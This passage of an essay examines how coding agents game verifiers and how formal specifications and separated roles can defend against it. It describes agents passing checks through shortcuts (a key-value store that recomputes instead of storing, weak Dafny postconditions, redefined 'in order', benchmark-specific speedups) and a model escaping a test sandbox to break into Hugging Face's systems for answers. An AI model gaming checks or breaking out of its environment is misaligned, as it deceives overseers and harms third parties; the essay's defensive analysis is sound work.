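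Even a perfect check can stop being useful for training, because a model learns as little from a problem it always solves as from one it always fails. Once the model always solves the problems it is given, developers need harder ones, but they can keep using the same check to decide which code to accept.

Some learned critics also hold up when a model is trained against them for a short time. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model using a judge that scored unfinished attempts against written criteria. The model solved 51.6% of its test problems, compared with 49.7% for one trained on test results. The judge and the tests ranked pairs of attempts the same way only 60% to 65% of the time, so a judge can be a useful reward without closely matching the tests. But Yao and colleagues had used test results from earlier attempts to write and weight the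 criteria, and a longer run would give the model more chances to find the judge's weaknesses.

### The database that stored nothing

Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a conference story from Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley. A coding agent was speeding up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name, or key, and returns it on request. The new version ran about six times faster and passed every test, but it no longer stored the data. The values in the benchmark followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each one when it was requested.

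The story had appeared in September 2026 in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, by Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, including Stoica. They cite a paper from May as its source, *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, by Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026). That paper describes Jitskit, which generates a key-value store for a particular workload. It reports that an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code, either hacked the reward or produced a slower store than Jitskit did. The case therefore comes from a research benchmark, not a company's live database.

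Krentsel and colleagues trace the failure to two causes. The requirements omitted the rule that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, which is so obvious that the researchers hadn't thought to write it down. The test environment also differed from real use, where nobody can predict the values. They argue that a proof would have fixed neither problem, since it could only show that the program met the written requirements in the described environment.

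That is true of the requirements they had. But someone who had to write a formal specification for a key-value store would probably begin with something like this:

*For every key k and value v, once a user stores v under k, reading k returns v until somebody changes or deletes it.*

No proof could show that the agent's program meets this specification. Suppose users store 1,000 values of 100 bytes each. That is 800,000 bits, so there are 2^800,000 possible combinations. A program that stores only a 64-bit starting number for the pattern has at most 2^64 states, so it must return the same answers for many different combinations. The tests missed this because they tried only values from the pattern, whereas the specification covers every value. A proof would have helped here, but only because writing the specification makes someone state the obvious requirement.

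### Where the pressure goes with proofs

A model can raise a static judge's score by writing more code, but making a proof longer or more confidently worded doesn't affect whether a kernel accepts it. The model could still find a bug in the kernel, like the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but a weak specification is usually easier to exploit.

Suppose the task is to return the position of a number x in a list, or −1 if x isn't there. A careless postcondition might require only this:

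*If the result is not −1, then x is at that position in the list.*

A program that always returns −1 satisfies this specification. If the verifier accepts 20% of honest attempts and every attempt that always returns −1, the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts grows fivefold in each round of the simple training described earlier. Requiring that the result be −1 only when x isn't in the list removes the shortcut.

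When Tan trained open models on Dafny programs, the share of attempts that earned the verifier's reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but closer inspection showed that models were exploiting weak specifications. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their programs using the verifier's messages. On the remaining tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the tasks and the training both differed, the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first result came from exploiting weak specifications. In both cases the verifier correctly checked programs against their specifications, so how much a pass showed about a program depended on the quality of its specification.

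Training can also reward a model for weakening definitions. If the model may define "in order" itself, it can choose a definition that every list satisfies. The theorem about sorting would keep the same wording but no longer show that the output is sorted.

Even if the specification and its definitions are sound, the model can exploit whatever they leave out, such as speed. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026), a blog post, describes GenDB-V, a Cornell project in which AI agents write and then formally verify database engines. On average, engines built for particular queries were 22 to 61 times as fast as two leading databases, DuckDB and Umbra. Thomas Neumann, the researcher behind Umbra, calculated that moving the data for one set of 22 queries through memory takes about 280 milliseconds. Umbra answers all 22 in about 540 milliseconds, so an engine that reads the same data could hardly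 be more than twice as fast.

According to the post, most of the speedup came from extra tables that the engines prepare for each query while loading the data. The engines also relied on how the benchmark's generator numbers its rows. They return correct answers for any database, as the proof requires, but someone with differently numbered data shouldn't expect the same speed. This is much less serious than losing the data, but a buyer who read "formally verified" next to "22 times faster" might assume that the proof also covered the speed.

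An agent may also attack the system that runs the check. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped the environment for a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Krentsel and colleagues count this as reward hacking, because the test's designers had assumed an isolation that didn't exist. A sound kernel is little help if the agent can alter the program that reports the kernel's result, so developers should run the kernel on a system the agent can't change.

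### Keeping the specification out of reach

The simplest safeguard is to fix the specification before the work begins and compare the statement the agent finally proves with the original. For example, Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes how agents repeatedly rewrote the lean-zip library to make it faster, while Lean rechecked the proof after every change. The resulting library compressed a 212 MB collection of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust, although other libraries were faster and lean-zip used more memory.

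A decompressor that had memorised the benchmark files would have failed the proof, because the theorem covers other data too. The theorem would have allowed a compressor that does nothing, but measuring the output's size would expose that at once. So the proof and the measurements check different requirements. This is one successful project, and nobody ran the same agents without the theorem to see how many bad changes it prevented.

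The quality of a fixed specification depends on its author, and an author who also has to produce the proof has a reason to write a specification that is easy to prove. To separate these roles, one person or agent writes the specification and tests it on outputs known to be right and wrong, and a person approves it. A different agent then writes the program and the proof, and may change nothing else. If that agent finds a case where the specification demands something impossible, it reports the case and the author decides what to do. The author's reward must not depend on whether the proof succeeds. AlphaProof Code, which Google DeepMind used on Signal's encryption library, has much of this structure, since a person approved the specification before other agents searched for proofs.

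The best direct evidence for separating the verifier from the builder concerns tests. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services that keep data between requests. They compared tests written by the agent that built each service with tests written by a separate verifier, which started without the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. The verifier's tests caught significantly more faults (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). The verifier also exposed ambiguities in the specification, but in rare cases its tests required the wrong result.

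The builders' original programs were correct, so the study shows that a fresh verifier notices what the builder forgot to test, but it provides little evidence about models that have learned to cheat. Using a verifier from a different company caught no additional faults, which is surprising because the models' findings overlapped so little in Echo's search for vulnerabilities. Sion and April may have planted faults that any careful reader of the specification would test for.

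They also propose hiding the verifier's tests from the builder. When a test fails, the builder receives the input that caused the failure, but not the test itself or a suggested fix. This makes it harder to fit the program to the tests, as the agent in *SpecBench* did with its compiler. Each reported failure still reveals a little about the tests, so after many rounds a team should judge the program on new ones.

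For proofs, a team can also use a script to check the axioms that Lean lists for each theorem and reject any proof that has a gap or trusts compiled code. The script takes very little compute, and the agent can't change the result by arguing. The list doesn't reveal a contradictory precondition, because Lean treats that as part of the theorem's statement, and it leaves out anything the specification's author assumed about the hardware or the users. The check reliably catches the shortcuts it covers, but no experiment seems to have trained a model against it and measured which other shortcuts the model finds.

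Unwritten requirements need a different kind of search. *AIChilles* (2026) compares a program that AI has repeatedly optimised with the human-written original, and looks for legitimate workloads on which the new version is worse. It found hidden weaknesses in several such programs. The comparison doesn't need a complete specification, because the original program serves as the standard. A team could use the same method on a verified database engine by renumbering the rows and timing it again.
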